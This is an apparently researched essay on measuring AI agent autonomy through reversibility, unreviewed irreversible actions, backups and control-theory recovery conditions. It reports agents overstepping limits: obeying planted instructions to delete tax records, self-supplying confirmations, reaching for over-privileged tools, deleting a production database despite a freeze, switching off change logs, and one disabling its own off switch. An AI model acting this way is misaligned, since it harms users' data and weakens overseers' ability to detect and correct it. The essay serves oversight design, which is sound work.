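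**empowerment = maximum over p(a) of I(A; S)**

Here A is the agent's action, or a sequence of actions of fixed length, and S is what its sensors register afterwards. The mutual information I(A; S), measured in bits, is how much someone would learn about the agent's choice by seeing the result. p(a) is the probability that the agent picks action a. Empowerment uses whichever probabilities make the mutual information largest, so it doesn't depend on how often the agent actually picks each action.

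If every action always has the same result, the formula becomes much simpler, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in *Empowerment*:

**empowerment = log₂(number of distinguishable states the agent can reach)**

Suppose an agent can make one tool call on a private file. It has four tools: make the file public, make it private, reverse the current setting, or leave it alone. The file can only end up public or private, so the agent's empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Another agent has only one tool, but it can share the file with any one of 16 groups, so that agent's empowerment is log₂ 16 = 4 bits.

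Empowerment also depends on how reliably actions work. If half of the first agent's attempts to make the file public silently fail, you can no longer tell from a private file whether the agent tried to publish it. The agent's empowerment falls from 1 bit to about 0.32 bits.

Empowerment also depends on the agent's situation. In a maze described by Salge and colleagues, an agent has the same five actions in every square: it can try to move in one of four directions or stay where it is. Over five steps, its empowerment ranges from 3.46 bits in the most confined squares (11 reachable squares) to 5.52 bits in the most open ones (about 46). Similarly, a password in a nearby file lets an agent reach more states with the same tools.

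However, empowerment does not measure danger. For example, two agents might look after a folder of ten files. One can delete files permanently, and the other can move them to a recycle bin and restore them. Either agent can also do nothing.

| Situation | Permanent deletion | Recycle bin |
|---|---|---|
| One call, all files in place | 11 states, 3.46 bits | 11 states, 3.46 bits |
| Two calls, all files in place | 56 states, 5.81 bits | 56 states, 5.81 bits |
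| One call, all files already removed | 1 state, 0 bits | 11 states, 3.46 bits |

The two agents start with equal empowerment, although only one can permanently destroy the files. That agent's empowerment drops to zero once it has destroyed them all. The calculation also gives the payroll file the same weight as an old draft.

Another drawback is that the original definition counts only effects the agent can perceive. In one example from Salge and colleagues' review, an agent that could push a box but not sense it had the same empowerment as if there were no box. By that standard, an email that upsets a thousand customers adds nothing to the agent's empowerment unless the agent sees the replies. For oversight, it would make more sense to count the states that matter to the people responsible.

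Choosing how many steps to look ahead is also difficult. A five-step calculation misses a password that takes six steps to find. A much longer one may count everything as reachable, and then it no longer distinguishes one situation from another. The number of possible sequences also grows exponentially with their length. The maze agent, with five possible actions at each step, has 3,125 five-step sequences, and an agent with a shell has far more possible commands at each step.

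*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) makes the problem more manageable by estimating a related quantity from records of what agents did. This estimate measures the influence an agent has when it behaves as usual, which may be much less than the influence it could have. It therefore lacks the main advantage of measuring the action space, which is that it gives a limit that holds even if the agent's behavior changes.

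### How likely the harm is, and whether anyone would notice

Agents with identical tools can behave very differently. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, gave eleven models 544 simulated tasks, each with six tools. All six could do the job, but three gave more authority or access than the job needed. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 each used one of those three unnecessarily in less than 10% of tasks, while the small open model Qwen3-8B did so in 64.9%.

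The same model, GPT-5.2, also behaved differently when the researchers made its narrower tools fail temporarily, for example with a connection error. It went straight to a more powerful tool in only 5 tasks, but turned to one in 13 tasks after trying one narrow tool and in 35 after trying two. Inspecting its tools would have given the same result in every case.

Yao and colleagues found an even wider spread when they tested five inexpensive models on a more clearly harmful action. The user asked the agent to list some notes and delete one called "old draft". The list contained a planted instruction to delete the user's tax records as well. In 240 runs each, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash never deleted the tax records, while GPT-4o-mini deleted them 215 times.

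In the version of the test with no confirmation step, all 180 attempts to delete the records succeeded, so the outcome depended entirely on whether the model tried. This is also the best argument for limiting the actions available to a model. With no way to delete the records, all five models would have scored zero, and nobody would have needed to predict which ones would obey the planted instruction.

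In another version, the delete tool ran only if the call included a confirmation. The model could supply the confirmation itself, and did so successfully in 127 of 169 attempts, even when the planted instruction didn't mention it. An inspector might still have counted the requirement as a safeguard.

A list of tools also doesn't show whether a person would see a harmful call before it ran. Yao and colleagues examined 41 open-source applications and developer toolkits that connect agents to MCP tools. By default, 7 ask the user before ordinary calls and 32 have no approval step, so the same delete tool can prompt the user in one application and run without approval in another. An estimated 90% of destructive tools have no confirmation step of their own.

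Inspecting an agent also doesn't show how soon someone would notice the harm it had done. If Agent A exposed the payroll folder, how long the folder stayed open would depend on how often someone at the company checks the sharing settings.

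## The case for measuring reversibility

If Agent A moves the wrong files to the recycle bin, an employee can still restore them a week later. If Agent B permanently deletes the wrong files, nobody can get them back, even if an employee notices within seconds. On this view, the autonomy that matters is how much an agent can do without a person that can't be undone. By that measure, an agent that sends a single unapproved payment may have acted more autonomously than one that edits a thousand documents overnight, if the owner can review the edits in the morning and undo the bad ones.

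Undoing a mistake also requires less of people than preventing it. A person has to predict what a harmful action will do in order to refuse it, often from a one-line description and while the agent waits, but they only have to see that the result is wrong to undo it. The same undo works whether the agent misread the request, followed an attacker's planted instruction or used a faulty tool.

If an agent takes 10,000 actions, 1% of them are mistakes, and each mistake takes ten minutes to undo, staff will spend about 17 hours undoing them. But if one of those 100 mistakes destroys the only copy of a customer database, it may do more damage than the other 99 combined, and staff can't undo it. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *POLAR* that one irreversible mistake can outweigh hours of correct work, and that the agent can't fix it afterwards by reasoning.

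### Rules that already depend on reversibility

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, an article about AI systems that write, defend and attack software, uses five criteria to decide how much autonomy to allow for an action:

- how severe the harm would be if the action were wrong
- whether, and how quickly, people could undo it
- whether there is time for a competent person to review it
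- whether something independent of the AI model can check it
- whether an attacker could influence it.

Ghanem ranks reversibility first because it "converts an error into a cost". But reversibility alone isn't enough to let software act without human involvement. The undo must also be automatic and fast, the possible harm must be small, an independent check must exist, and attackers must have little influence.

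Ghanem wants a person to decide in advance which reversible actions an agent may take when there is no time to ask. For example, the agent may block a suspicious internet address if the block expires automatically. It may also disconnect a live server from the network if the company has tested a way to restore the server automatically. If the company hasn't, the same agent needs a person's approval for the same disconnection.

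Ghanem also points to the Replit incident. The freeze on changes didn't stop the agent from deleting the live database, but the data could be recovered from a snapshot the platform had kept. The incident illustrates the argument well, but it is one case, and the article reports no experiment comparing reversibility with the other criteria.

Like the EU's AI Act, Singapore's official guidance addresses reversibility. In its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) tells organizations to consider whether they could easily reverse an agent's changes. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which it can reschedule after an error, with one that emails people outside the organization. It also warns that a change can be hard to reverse because it creates an obligation, such as a contract or a sale. IMDA recommends human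 approval before irreversible actions, including permanent deletions, payments and outgoing messages.

In one of IMDA's case studies, the business automation software company Dayos decided how much autonomy to give its agent by scoring each type of internal IT request. The scores covered the severity of a mistake, whether people could undo it, and whether they could realistically review each step. The agent now handles about 60% of requests without an engineer, including password resets and access requests, which Dayos considers fully reversible. For another 30%, an engineer has to approve the agent's proposed fix. The agent doesn't work on the remaining 10%, which includes changes to security settings.

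A reviewer regularly audits a sample of the requests that the agent handled without an engineer. The access requests among them probably don't count as "fully reversible", because Dayos can revoke access that the agent gave to the wrong person but can't take back what that person has already read.

### Restoring a state and compensating for a change

Two older fields define "undo" more precisely. One is automated planning, the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. In STRIPS, a standard way of writing such problems, a state is a set of facts, and an action adds or removes some of them. An action is reversible if some sequence of actions restores the state that existed before it.

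*Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming* (2021) concentrates on a stricter property, uniform reversibility, in which the same sequence has to work whatever the earlier state was:

**π(a(s)) = s for every state s in S where action a is possible**

Here a(s) is the state after the action, π is the undo sequence, and S is the set of states under consideration.

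If an agent sets a public file to private, making it public again restores the earlier state. If the file was already private, the correct undo is to do nothing. People can undo the action in both cases, but no single sequence of steps works for both, so the action isn't uniformly reversible. Whoever undoes it needs to know the old setting, and has to guess if nobody recorded it.

The definition also covers only the facts in the model. If the model contains only the file's sharing setting, publishing the payroll file for an hour counts as fully reversible, even though anyone who downloaded it still has a copy.

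Database researchers have had to handle changes that can't simply be taken back. A transaction is a group of changes that a database makes either completely or not at all. A long transaction can keep other users waiting for the same data. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed splitting it into a "saga" of short transactions, each of which takes effect immediately and has a compensating transaction to offset it. If the fourth transaction fails, the system compensates for the third, then the second, then the first.

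Other users may act on a step before the system compensates for it, so a saga can't guarantee that everything will be as if the step had never happened. It is meant to reach an acceptable state instead. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* notes that a compensating transaction sometimes has to restore a database's consistency, whereas an ordinary transaction only has to preserve it. For instance, after a flight booking is cancelled, the number of free seats should match the passenger list again.

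A travel booking can involve all of these possibilities. Suppose an agent arranges a work trip for the wrong week:

| Step | What people can do about it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the dates in a shared itinerary | Restore the earlier version | Nothing |
| Books a €400 flight | Cancel it for a €320 refund | €80 lost |
| Pays €600 for a non-refundable hotel room | Nothing | €600 lost |

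The itinerary can be restored. Cancelling the flight only compensates for the booking, since the company still loses €80 and may find that the right flight now costs more. The hotel payment can be neither undone nor compensated for. A saga would work backward from the hotel payment but have no compensating step for it, and the company would lose €680 in total.

If the agent had asked for approval just before paying the hotel, and the person had noticed the wrong dates, the loss would have been €80. An approval prompt before the itinerary change would have given them the same chance to notice the dates, but so would reading the itinerary afterwards.

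### What an agent can roll back

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) applies these ideas to cases where a user changes the instructions while an agent is working. It distinguishes the agent's own state from the state of the world. The agent's own state is the information it is working from, including its plan and the results of earlier steps. Software can always roll this back by cutting the record off at an earlier point. The state of the world is harder to restore. Removing the wrong dates from the agent's record, for example, doesn't bring back the €600.

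They sort actions into four classes by their effect on the world:

| Class | Definition | Examples | Cost if the user changes their mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Changes nothing in the world | Reading a file, searching for flights | None |
| Reversible | Another action exactly undoes it | Creating a file | Usually small |
| Compensable | No exact undo, but a later action leads to an acceptable state | Booking a ticket that can be cancelled for a fee | Unavoidable |
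| Irreversible | No compensation, or only at a prohibitive cost | Deleting the only copy of some data | The new request can't be fully met |

Zhai and colleagues use "idempotent" only for actions that leave the world unchanged, which is a little misleading. In computing, the word normally describes any action that has no further effect when repeated, including permanently deleting a file.

They conclude that an agent's flexibility is limited by how far its past actions can be undone, however good its model is. A better model might avoid sending the wrong email, but it can't unsend one, so the limit applies to repairing mistakes and has little bearing on how many the agent makes.

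The experiments used DeepSeek-V3 as the agent in 1,008 runs of simulated event planning, travel booking and report publishing. Partway through each run, the user's instructions changed and contradicted something the agent had already done. One method rolled back only as far as the first action that conflicted with the new instructions. It discarded an average of 0.78 completed actions per run, compared with 11.41 when the agent undid what it could and started again. A language model rated the quality of the results about the same, at 3.07 and 3.17 on a five-point scale.

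The researchers also compared that method with an agent that knew the final instructions from the start. The gap in quality was 0.19 points when all the available tools were idempotent or reversible, and between 0.44 and 0.77 when some were not. This supports the idea that errors do less damage when people can undo everything. But the gap was largest when only a quarter of the tools lacked an exact undo, and smaller when three quarters did, so the results don't show that each additional tool without one widens the gap.

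Zhai and colleagues summarize a task with its "reversibility ratio", the share of available tools that are idempotent or reversible. A company can calculate it before the agent starts. But the ratio doesn't measure the share of actions that are idempotent or reversible, because agents don't use all their tools equally. An AI agent that books travel with one payment tool and three search tools may run a hundred searches for every payment. Zhai and colleagues are therefore wrong to infer that if 25% of the tools are compensable or irreversible, at least 25% of the agent's actions should be too, on average.

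### Two measures from one log

Counting actions instead of tools solves that problem. Two candidate measures are:

- **irreversible share = irreversible actions ÷ all actions**
- **unreviewed share = irreversible actions taken without review ÷ all irreversible actions**

"Review" here means that a person approved the specific action before it ran. Consider an invented log of 200 calls from an agent that books travel:

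| Action | Class | Calls | Approved beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for flights and hotels | Idempotent | 140 | 0 |
| Editing draft itineraries | Reversible | 40 | 0 |
| Booking flights that can be cancelled for a fee | Compensable | 12 | 3 |
| Paying for non-refundable rooms | Irreversible | 8 | 6 |

The results depend on where the company puts the flight bookings:

| | Only room payments count as irreversible | Flight bookings count too |
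|---|---|---|
| Irreversible share | 8 ÷ 200 = 4% | 20 ÷ 200 = 10% |
| Unreviewed share | 2 ÷ 8 = 25% | 11 ÷ 20 = 55% |

Either choice is acceptable, but a company that publishes the figures has to state which one it made. Kang and colleagues avoid a strict cutoff by scoring actions from 0 to 1. A compensable action loses points according to what people can't get back, so if the €80 fee counted as a 20% loss, the flight booking could score at most 0.8. A sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, so one non-refundable room gives the whole trip a score of zero.

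Adding reversible actions lowers the irreversible share. If the agent runs another 1,000 searches, the share falls from 4% to 0.7%, although the agent has made the same eight room payments. The unreviewed share stays at 25%, but it doesn't show how many irreversible actions went unreviewed. An agent that makes one irreversible payment without approval scores 100%, while one that makes 1,000 and gets approval for 900 scores only 10%, despite making 100 without approval. A report should therefore give the number of unreviewed irreversible actions, two in this log, alongside the percentage.

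Anthropic found that 0.8% of its customers' tool calls appeared irreversible. This is an irreversible share, and the unreviewed share can't be calculated from it. In a sample of about a million calls, roughly 8,000 appeared irreversible and at least 270,000 had no human in the loop. The published figures don't show how many calls were in both groups, so the unreviewed share could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

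*The Controllability Trap* (2026) proposes a cumulative limit for military agents. Each action gets an irreversibility score from 0 to 1, which also reflects how many people or systems it affects and how urgently someone would have to reverse it. When the running total reaches a set budget, the agent has to stop until a person authorizes it to continue. If each room payment scored 1 and each flight booking 0.2, a budget of 2 would allow two payments or ten bookings before a check. Unlike either share, this limits how much an agent can commit to between human decisions.

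A company could also make the agent refuse every action that people can't undo, but that can leave it completing less of its work. Kang and colleagues tested a gate that blocked changes that had no complete undo sequence or scored below 0.80. They used six models in simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. The average task score rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and industry. One small model, Llama 3.1 8B, improved from 0.29 to 0.47 on airline tasks, while gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.46 to 0.21 on retail tasks. The results show that agents often need to take actions that people can't reliably undo in order to be useful. However, the scores measure completed work, not prevented harm, so they can't show whether blocking those actions was worthwhile.

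### Stakes or autonomy?

The main objection is that reversibility doesn't measure autonomy. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, build on Feng and colleagues' distinction between what an agent can do and how much it involves its user. They count reversibility as part of what an agent can do, because whether people can undo an action depends on the tool and the practical difficulty of undoing it, not on who authorized it.

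In one of their examples, an agent updates a record or sends a formal notice only when an official tells it to. In another, an agent scans new legislation around the clock and posts briefings to an internal dashboard, but can't alter any official record. The first agent would rank higher on the irreversible share, although a person directs everything it does.

Anthropic's separate scores for risk and autonomy reflect the same distinction. IMDA likewise lists reversibility among the factors that affect how bad a failure would be, and autonomy among those that affect how likely it is.

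The objection is valid for the irreversible share, which contains no information about what people do. That share is also an incomplete measure of stakes. Sending a thank-you note is irreversible but harmless, while an agent that takes a hospital's records offline for an hour may do serious harm even if staff later restore every record. *Can You Undo It?* (2026), which proposes its own reversibility classes, therefore keeps severity and authorization as separate checks.

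The unreviewed share is a better measure. It is zero for the agent that sends formal notices, because an official orders each one, and it rises only when the agent does something final without a person's approval. Autonomy itself also depends partly on reversibility, because reviewing an action afterward gives people control over it only if they can still change it. If a manager checks the travel agent's work every evening, the manager can still change any of the draft itineraries but can only find out about the non-refundable rooms, which are already paid for. An activity log would record the same evening review for both.

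Safin and Balta come close to measuring reversibility. They argue that a more autonomous agent should have narrower powers because people have less chance to correct it, and they separate their two highest levels of agency by how hard the agent's changes are to undo. A pending note that a caseworker can edit is on the lower of these levels, and a completed filing that takes a formal cancellation or appeal to reverse is on the higher one.

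Reversibility helps determine whether a later review gives people any control, but the unreviewed share of irreversible actions isn't a general measure of autonomy. The agent that scans legislation takes no irreversible actions, so the share is undefined, yet the agent works all year with hardly anyone directing it. To describe how independently it works, its owner still needs to know how often people step in and how long it runs alone. The owner of the travel agent wants to know how much money could be gone before the evening review, and would learn more from the two unapproved room payments than from those measures.

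## What control theory adds: recovery depends on time, means and detection

When the travel agent books a flight for the wrong week, the company can cancel it for a partial refund. If nobody notices until the plane has left, the company gets nothing back. The booking's reversibility class is the same in both cases, but people can fix the mistake only if they notice it before the plane leaves.

Control theory is the branch of engineering for keeping a system, such as an aircraft or a chemical plant, within limits. Engineers use it to classify situations, rather than actions, by whether a controller can still recover from them with the time and means available.

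### A car that can no longer stop

Suppose a car is traveling toward a wall at 20 meters per second (72 km/h). On a dry road, its brakes can take 8 meters per second off its speed every second. The basic terms of control theory apply to it as follows:

- The state is the information needed to work out what could happen next, here the car's speed and its distance from the wall.
- The control input is whatever the driver can choose, here how hard to brake.
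- A disturbance is an influence the driver can't choose, such as a wet patch on the road.
- The safe set contains every state in which the car hasn't hit the wall.
- The reachable set contains every state the car could get into within a given time.
- The backward reachable set starts from an outcome and contains the states that lead to it. For a crash, these are the states from which the car will hit the wall however hard the driver brakes.

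The car needs 20² ÷ (2 × 8) = 25 meters to stop. At 20 meters from the wall it is undamaged, so it is still in the safe set, but the crash is already certain. At 30 meters the driver can still prevent it.

*Ecosystem Viable Yields* (2011), which credits the concept to the mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin, defines the viability kernel as the set of starting states from which a decision maker can keep a system acceptable forever. For the car, it is the safe set minus the states from which a crash is certain.

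*Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018) gives a procedure for finding the kernel when the number of states and actions is limited. The procedure starts with every action that doesn't cause immediate failure, then removes any action that leads to a state with no safe action left. That may leave other states without a safe action, so the removal step repeats until there is nothing more to remove.

A disturbance makes the kernel smaller. If a wet road halves the braking power, the car needs 50 meters to stop. A driver who doesn't know whether the road ahead is wet has to assume that it is. Control theorists call the states from which the controller can stay safe, whatever the disturbance, the discriminating kernel. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation* (2023) defines it formally. If there is no disturbance, it is the same as the viability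 kernel.

Delay has a similar effect, because the car covers another 20 meters for every second that the driver looks away:

| Distance needed to stop | Dry road | Wet road |
|---|---|---|
| Driver brakes immediately | 25 m | 50 m |
| Driver looks away for one second first | 45 m | 70 m |

### The recovery condition

For an AI agent, the state includes the company's files, accounts and permissions, the age of its backups, and what outsiders have already seen. The agent's further actions can be treated as the disturbance, since the people overseeing it don't choose them. This doesn't assume that the agent is hostile. The control input is whatever those people can do in response, such as stopping the agent, restoring a backup, revoking a password or cancelling an order.

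The capture basin fits the situation of an agent's overseers more closely than the viability kernel does. A driver has to avoid the crash altogether, but overseers often find out about harm after it has happened and then try to repair it. *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017) defines the capture basin as the states from which a system can reach a target while staying within certain limits on the way. If a hospital's records go offline, the target might be working records and the limit might be an hour without them. The recoverable set, in this sense, contains every state from which the overseers can return to an acceptable one with the means and time they have.

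The recovery condition is then:

**Reach(x, D) ⊆ R**

Here x is the state just before a harmful action, D is the detection delay, Reach(x, D) is the set of states the agent can bring about within that delay, and R is the recoverable set. In words, people must still be able to repair whatever the agent does before somebody notices. If the agent can keep working while they respond, R must contain only states from which their remedies would succeed despite its continued actions.

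This condition is a new construction from standard definitions, meant for comparing the four measures of autonomy. It isn't an established result about AI agents. Its closest precedent comes from Abdi, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems*, who wanted to protect machinery even if an attacker took over the computer controlling it. Their system regularly restarts the computer from a clean copy of its software. After each restart, with its network connections still off, the computer works out how long it can run before the next restart. It has to meet three requirements:

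1. Even with an attacker in full control, the machinery can't leave the safe set before the next restart is complete.
2. After that restart, a simple backup controller can keep the machinery in the safe set.
3. Within a fixed time, the backup controller can bring the machinery to a state from which it can keep it safe indefinitely.

For a small laboratory helicopter, the longest safe interval was 1.23 seconds. For a simulated warehouse that had to stay between 20°C and 30°C, it was up to 6,235 seconds, or about an hour and three quarters. The attacker has complete control in both cases, but the warehouse's interval is longer because it heats up slowly. Because the helicopter's main controller had to restart so often, it was available only about 64% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the warehouse's.

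This works even if nobody notices the attack, because a separate timer triggers the restart. A company could similarly schedule reviews of an agent's work instead of waiting for something to look wrong, but a review only helps if the reviewer recognizes the harm.

Three of the four measures of autonomy relate to the recovery condition. Action space determines the size of the reachable set, because more tools and broader credentials let the agent reach more states in the same time. Unattended time affects the detection delay, because people usually can't notice a problem while they're away. They can also overlook it when they come back, so the delay may be much longer than any unattended stretch. The available ways to undo actions determine the recoverable set. The intervention rate isn't part of the condition, although it may provide some evidence of whether people notice problems.

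Agent B fails the condition if the company has no backups, because a permanent deletion can't be undone however quickly someone detects it. The company would have to take the deletion tool away, review each deletion before it runs, or start making backups. Most of Agent A's mistakes are recoverable, but if it exposes the payroll folder, the company can fully recover only until an outsider opens it.

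The condition is strict because it covers everything the agent could do, however unlikely. Almost any agent that can email customers would fail it. Many companies would reasonably accept a small chance of a minor irreparable mistake, so a practical version needs to account for how likely and how severe mistakes are.

### Seven days of backups

The same undo method can repair a mistake or fail to, depending on when someone notices the mistake. Suppose a company backs up its supplier database every midnight and keeps each backup for seven days. At noon on June 1, an agent tidying the database overwrites 400 suppliers' phone numbers. The last clean backup is from midnight that morning, and the company's software will delete it at the start of June 8. Staff also make about 200 other changes to the database every day.

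| When someone notices | Clean backup left? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 day (noon, June 2) | Yes | Staff restore the numbers and redo 300 other changes |
| After 6 days (noon, June 7) | Yes, for another 12 hours | Staff restore the numbers and redo 1,300 other changes |
| After 10 days (noon, June 11) | No | The company has lost the 400 numbers |

After ten days, the company still has seven backups, but the oldest dates from three and a half days after the mistake, so all seven contain the wrong numbers.

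The company had six and a half days to notice this mistake. If the agent had made it just before midnight, the last clean backup would already have been almost a day old, leaving about six days. A weekly check therefore can't guarantee recovery, even though the company keeps its backups for a week. The company could check every five days, which would leave about a day for the restore, or it could keep checking weekly and store backups for 14 days.

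A change in the agent's permissions could undermine either solution. If the agent can also delete backups, it can destroy the clean copy minutes after overwriting the numbers. An inspector who had classified overwriting a phone number as reversible because the company has backups would then have to reclassify it, even though the tool that does the overwriting is the same.

### Knowing what needs undoing

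People also need to know what state the system is in. In control theory, a system is observable if someone can work out its state from the available measurements. A driver in thick fog may have working brakes and plenty of room to stop, but not know when to brake. Abdi and colleagues' guarantee likewise doesn't hold if an attacker can jam the sensors, because the backup controller would then act on false readings.

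For an AI agent, many of the measurements are logs. Suppose an agent switches off a database's change log at 2:00, changes the bank details of 50 of the company's 10,000 suppliers, and switches the log back on at 2:10. One click restores the log setting, but it can't recover the ten minutes of missing entries. An employee could have used those entries to find and correct all 50 records in an hour. Without them, the company may not find out until a supplier complains about a missing payment, and even then it won't know which other records are wrong.

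Switching off the log therefore delays detection, and it can make other changes unrecoverable even though the database still has an edit button. Agents have weakened monitoring in real incidents.

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, give an example of the same difficulty. A robot can move to a place that certainly has a way back, but the way back is equally likely to be through either of two doors, and the robot can't find out which. Moldovan and Abbeel consider the move unsafe, even though a way back exists in either case, because no single plan is likely enough to work. Similarly, backups that contain the old value are of little use to an employee who can't tell which version is correct.

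### Irreversible mistakes in reinforcement learning

Researchers in reinforcement learning dealt with these problems before language-model agents became common. Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error, rewarding behavior that works. A robot that learns this way can drive into a hole before it has learned to avoid holes, and then it can't learn anything more.

The guarantees of many exploration methods relied on ergodicity, the assumption that a system can eventually get from any state to any other. Moldovan and Abbeel informally describe an ergodic world as one where "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". Most physical systems aren't like that, so Moldovan and Abbeel added a safety requirement that a robot recalled at a random moment must be able to return home with a chosen probability.

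A test of the idea used a simulated Mars rover and real terrain data. Instructions from Earth take 16.6 minutes to arrive, during which the rover can travel about 20 meters, so it can get into trouble before anyone can help. It can also go down slopes that it can't climb back up. An ordinary exploration method soon got stuck in a crater. Preserving the rover's ability to return made it both safer and more useful. With a 98% chance of being able to return, the rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain more than twice as much as the ordinary method did, and with a 70% chance, about eleven times as much.

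Moldovan and Abbeel also showed that an individual action isn't always safe or unsafe in itself. In one of their examples, the same action in the same state can belong to a safe plan or an unsafe one, depending on what the robot does next. They mainly require that the robot can return eventually, but they note that their method can also handle a deadline. An agent's overseers would need the version with a deadline, since backups expire and refund periods end.

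In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained software to undo its own work. One policy, or rule for choosing actions, learned the task while a second learned to return everything to the starting position. Before each action, the second policy estimated how well it could reset things afterwards. If the estimate was too low, it blocked the action and took over. In a simulated task where a robot arm pushed a puck, this method eventually performed as well as ordinary training with half as many manual resets. For a simulated animal running on a cliff, it needed about a tenth as many.

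However, the second policy couldn't recognize a dangerous state until it had been in that state or a similar one. This is a serious limitation when the first mistake could destroy a customer database. The method also treated every manual reset as equally bad, whether the robot had pushed a block out of reach or broken a glass.

*REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) tested such methods more severely, using simulated robot tasks with an adjustable amount of irreversibility. In one task, a robot has to get past an area that pulls it in. When this trap was largest and its pull was stronger than the robot's motor, the method from *Leave no Trace* got permanently stuck in almost every run. It never did when the layout was the same but the pull was weaker, which shows that irreversibility caused the failures. One method that planned ahead with a learned model of its surroundings did learn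 to avoid the trap, although it got stuck while exploring.

Their most useful result for oversight comes from a robot arm pushing a cube near the edge of a table. A learned detector was very good at predicting which situations would end with the cube on the floor. In one of the harder versions of the task, it scored 0.976, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the cube fell out of reach in 95.4% of runs, whether or not the robot acted on the warning, because the arm couldn't reach around the cube to stop it. A perfect detector made no difference either. Similarly, a company that has no backup can't restore its data, even if it gets an alert within a second.

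Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, addressed the size of an irreversible change. A simple penalty for making the earlier state unreachable is the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Their alternative, relative reachability, measures how many options an action removes:

**penalty = average over all states s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0)**

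R(x, s) measures how easily the agent can get from state x to state s, from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain). Suppose there are 100 states, all of which would have remained reachable without the agent. If its action makes 40 of them unreachable and leaves the rest unaffected, the penalty is 0.4. In a test where the agent had to push a box out of its way, the simple penalty let it push the box into a corner, from which nobody could move it. Relative reachability made the agent take a longer path and leave the box where it could still be moved.

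The result also depends on the baseline, the state used for comparison. In a simulated sushi restaurant, an agent had to walk past a conveyor belt carrying sushi to a customer. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent took the sushi off the belt, because the customer eating it would be an irreversible change. Krakovna and colleagues avoided this by comparing the outcome of each action with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at that step. Another baseline, in which the agent had never acted, led some versions of the agent to disable their own off switch. A penalty for irreversible effects can therefore make oversight worse if its baseline is badly chosen.

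Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, estimated reversibility from the order of events. Ferret (2021), in *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, explains this with a glass and a rubber ball. A glass is always on the table before it lies broken on the floor, so the order is certain and the fall is probably irreversible. A ball bounces back up, so if two pictures of it are shuffled, either could have come first. Grinsztajn and colleagues trained a neural network to put such pairs in order and treated high confidence as a sign of irreversibility.

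They used these estimates to discourage irreversible actions or to block them. In a game where the player balances a pole on a cart, blocking them let even random choices reach the maximum score of 50,000, while standard methods typically scored below 3,000. Discouraging them worked better in Sokoban, a puzzle where the player pushes boxes around a warehouse. Only about 1% of Sokoban moves are irreversible, but about half of the levels require at least one. Some reversible moves are also hard to recognize as reversible. In one example, moving a box back from a wall took 17 actions.

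The order of events isn't always a reliable guide. *Learning to Undo* (2025) points out that the method compares events only within a fixed period, so it can miss an undo that takes longer. Shaik and Venkataraman note that once an object is lying on the floor, each moment looks the same as the next. The order of events then doesn't show whether the robot can pick the object up. Learned estimates can still be used in oversight. In *When to Ask for Help* (2022), an agent uses them to check whether its current state appears irreversible, as part of deciding when it needs human help.

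### Reachability for language-model agents

Some recent work applies reachability to language models. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (2025) looks for internal states of a model that lead to harmful text, so that software can intervene before the model writes it. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) criticizes safeguards that judge only one step at a time, because each step may look acceptable until harm is unavoidable. Neither paper addresses how long people take to notice what an agent has done with its tools.

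In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates*, Baheri and Wei (2026) built a filter that sits between an agent and its tools and limits the probability of irreversible harm during a task. An engineer first defines the state as a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent is in a protected folder and whether it has confirmation for a change. Logs of earlier tasks show how often each kind of tool call leads from one state to another.

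The filter's calculation works backward from the end of the task:

**risk with k steps left = the highest risk among the permitted actions, averaging over their possible results with k − 1 steps left**

Suppose the riskiest permitted action has a 10% chance of leading to a state where the worst next action causes harm half the time. Otherwise the first action is harmless. The risk over two steps is then 5%. If that exceeds the chosen limit, the filter has to forbid one of the two actions. The calculation assumes the worst choice at every step, so the limit applies to any model the company uses with the filter.

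The filter doesn't need logs that contain accidents. Baheri and Wei treat an action that nobody has tried in a given state as highly uncertain, and the filter blocks it if it could lead to harm. In a simulated file system, they compared the filter with a method that treated actions missing from the logs as harmless. That method calculated a risk of zero, but a simulated attacker caused harm every time. The filter prevented this harm while forbidding only 4.2% of the possible combinations of state and action.

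They then ran a scripted agent and six versions of agents using small Qwen2.5 models, for a total of 1,050 tasks. In some tasks, a file contained a planted instruction to delete the company's production logs and email them out. Without the filter, the share of tasks that ended in harm ranged from zero to 84.7%, depending on the agent, and with the filter it was zero for every agent. The largest Qwen model completed 55.3% of its tasks with or without the filter. A smaller one improved from 3.3% to 38.7% because the filter stopped it from skipping a confirmation, and it then went back to get one.

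This is good evidence that reachability can work for a tool-using agent, at least in a simulation with five tools besides stopping. The guarantee holds only if the chosen facts cover everything relevant. When Baheri and Wei left out whether the agent had confirmation, a statistical test detected the omission. They note, however, that passing the test doesn't prove the facts are complete.

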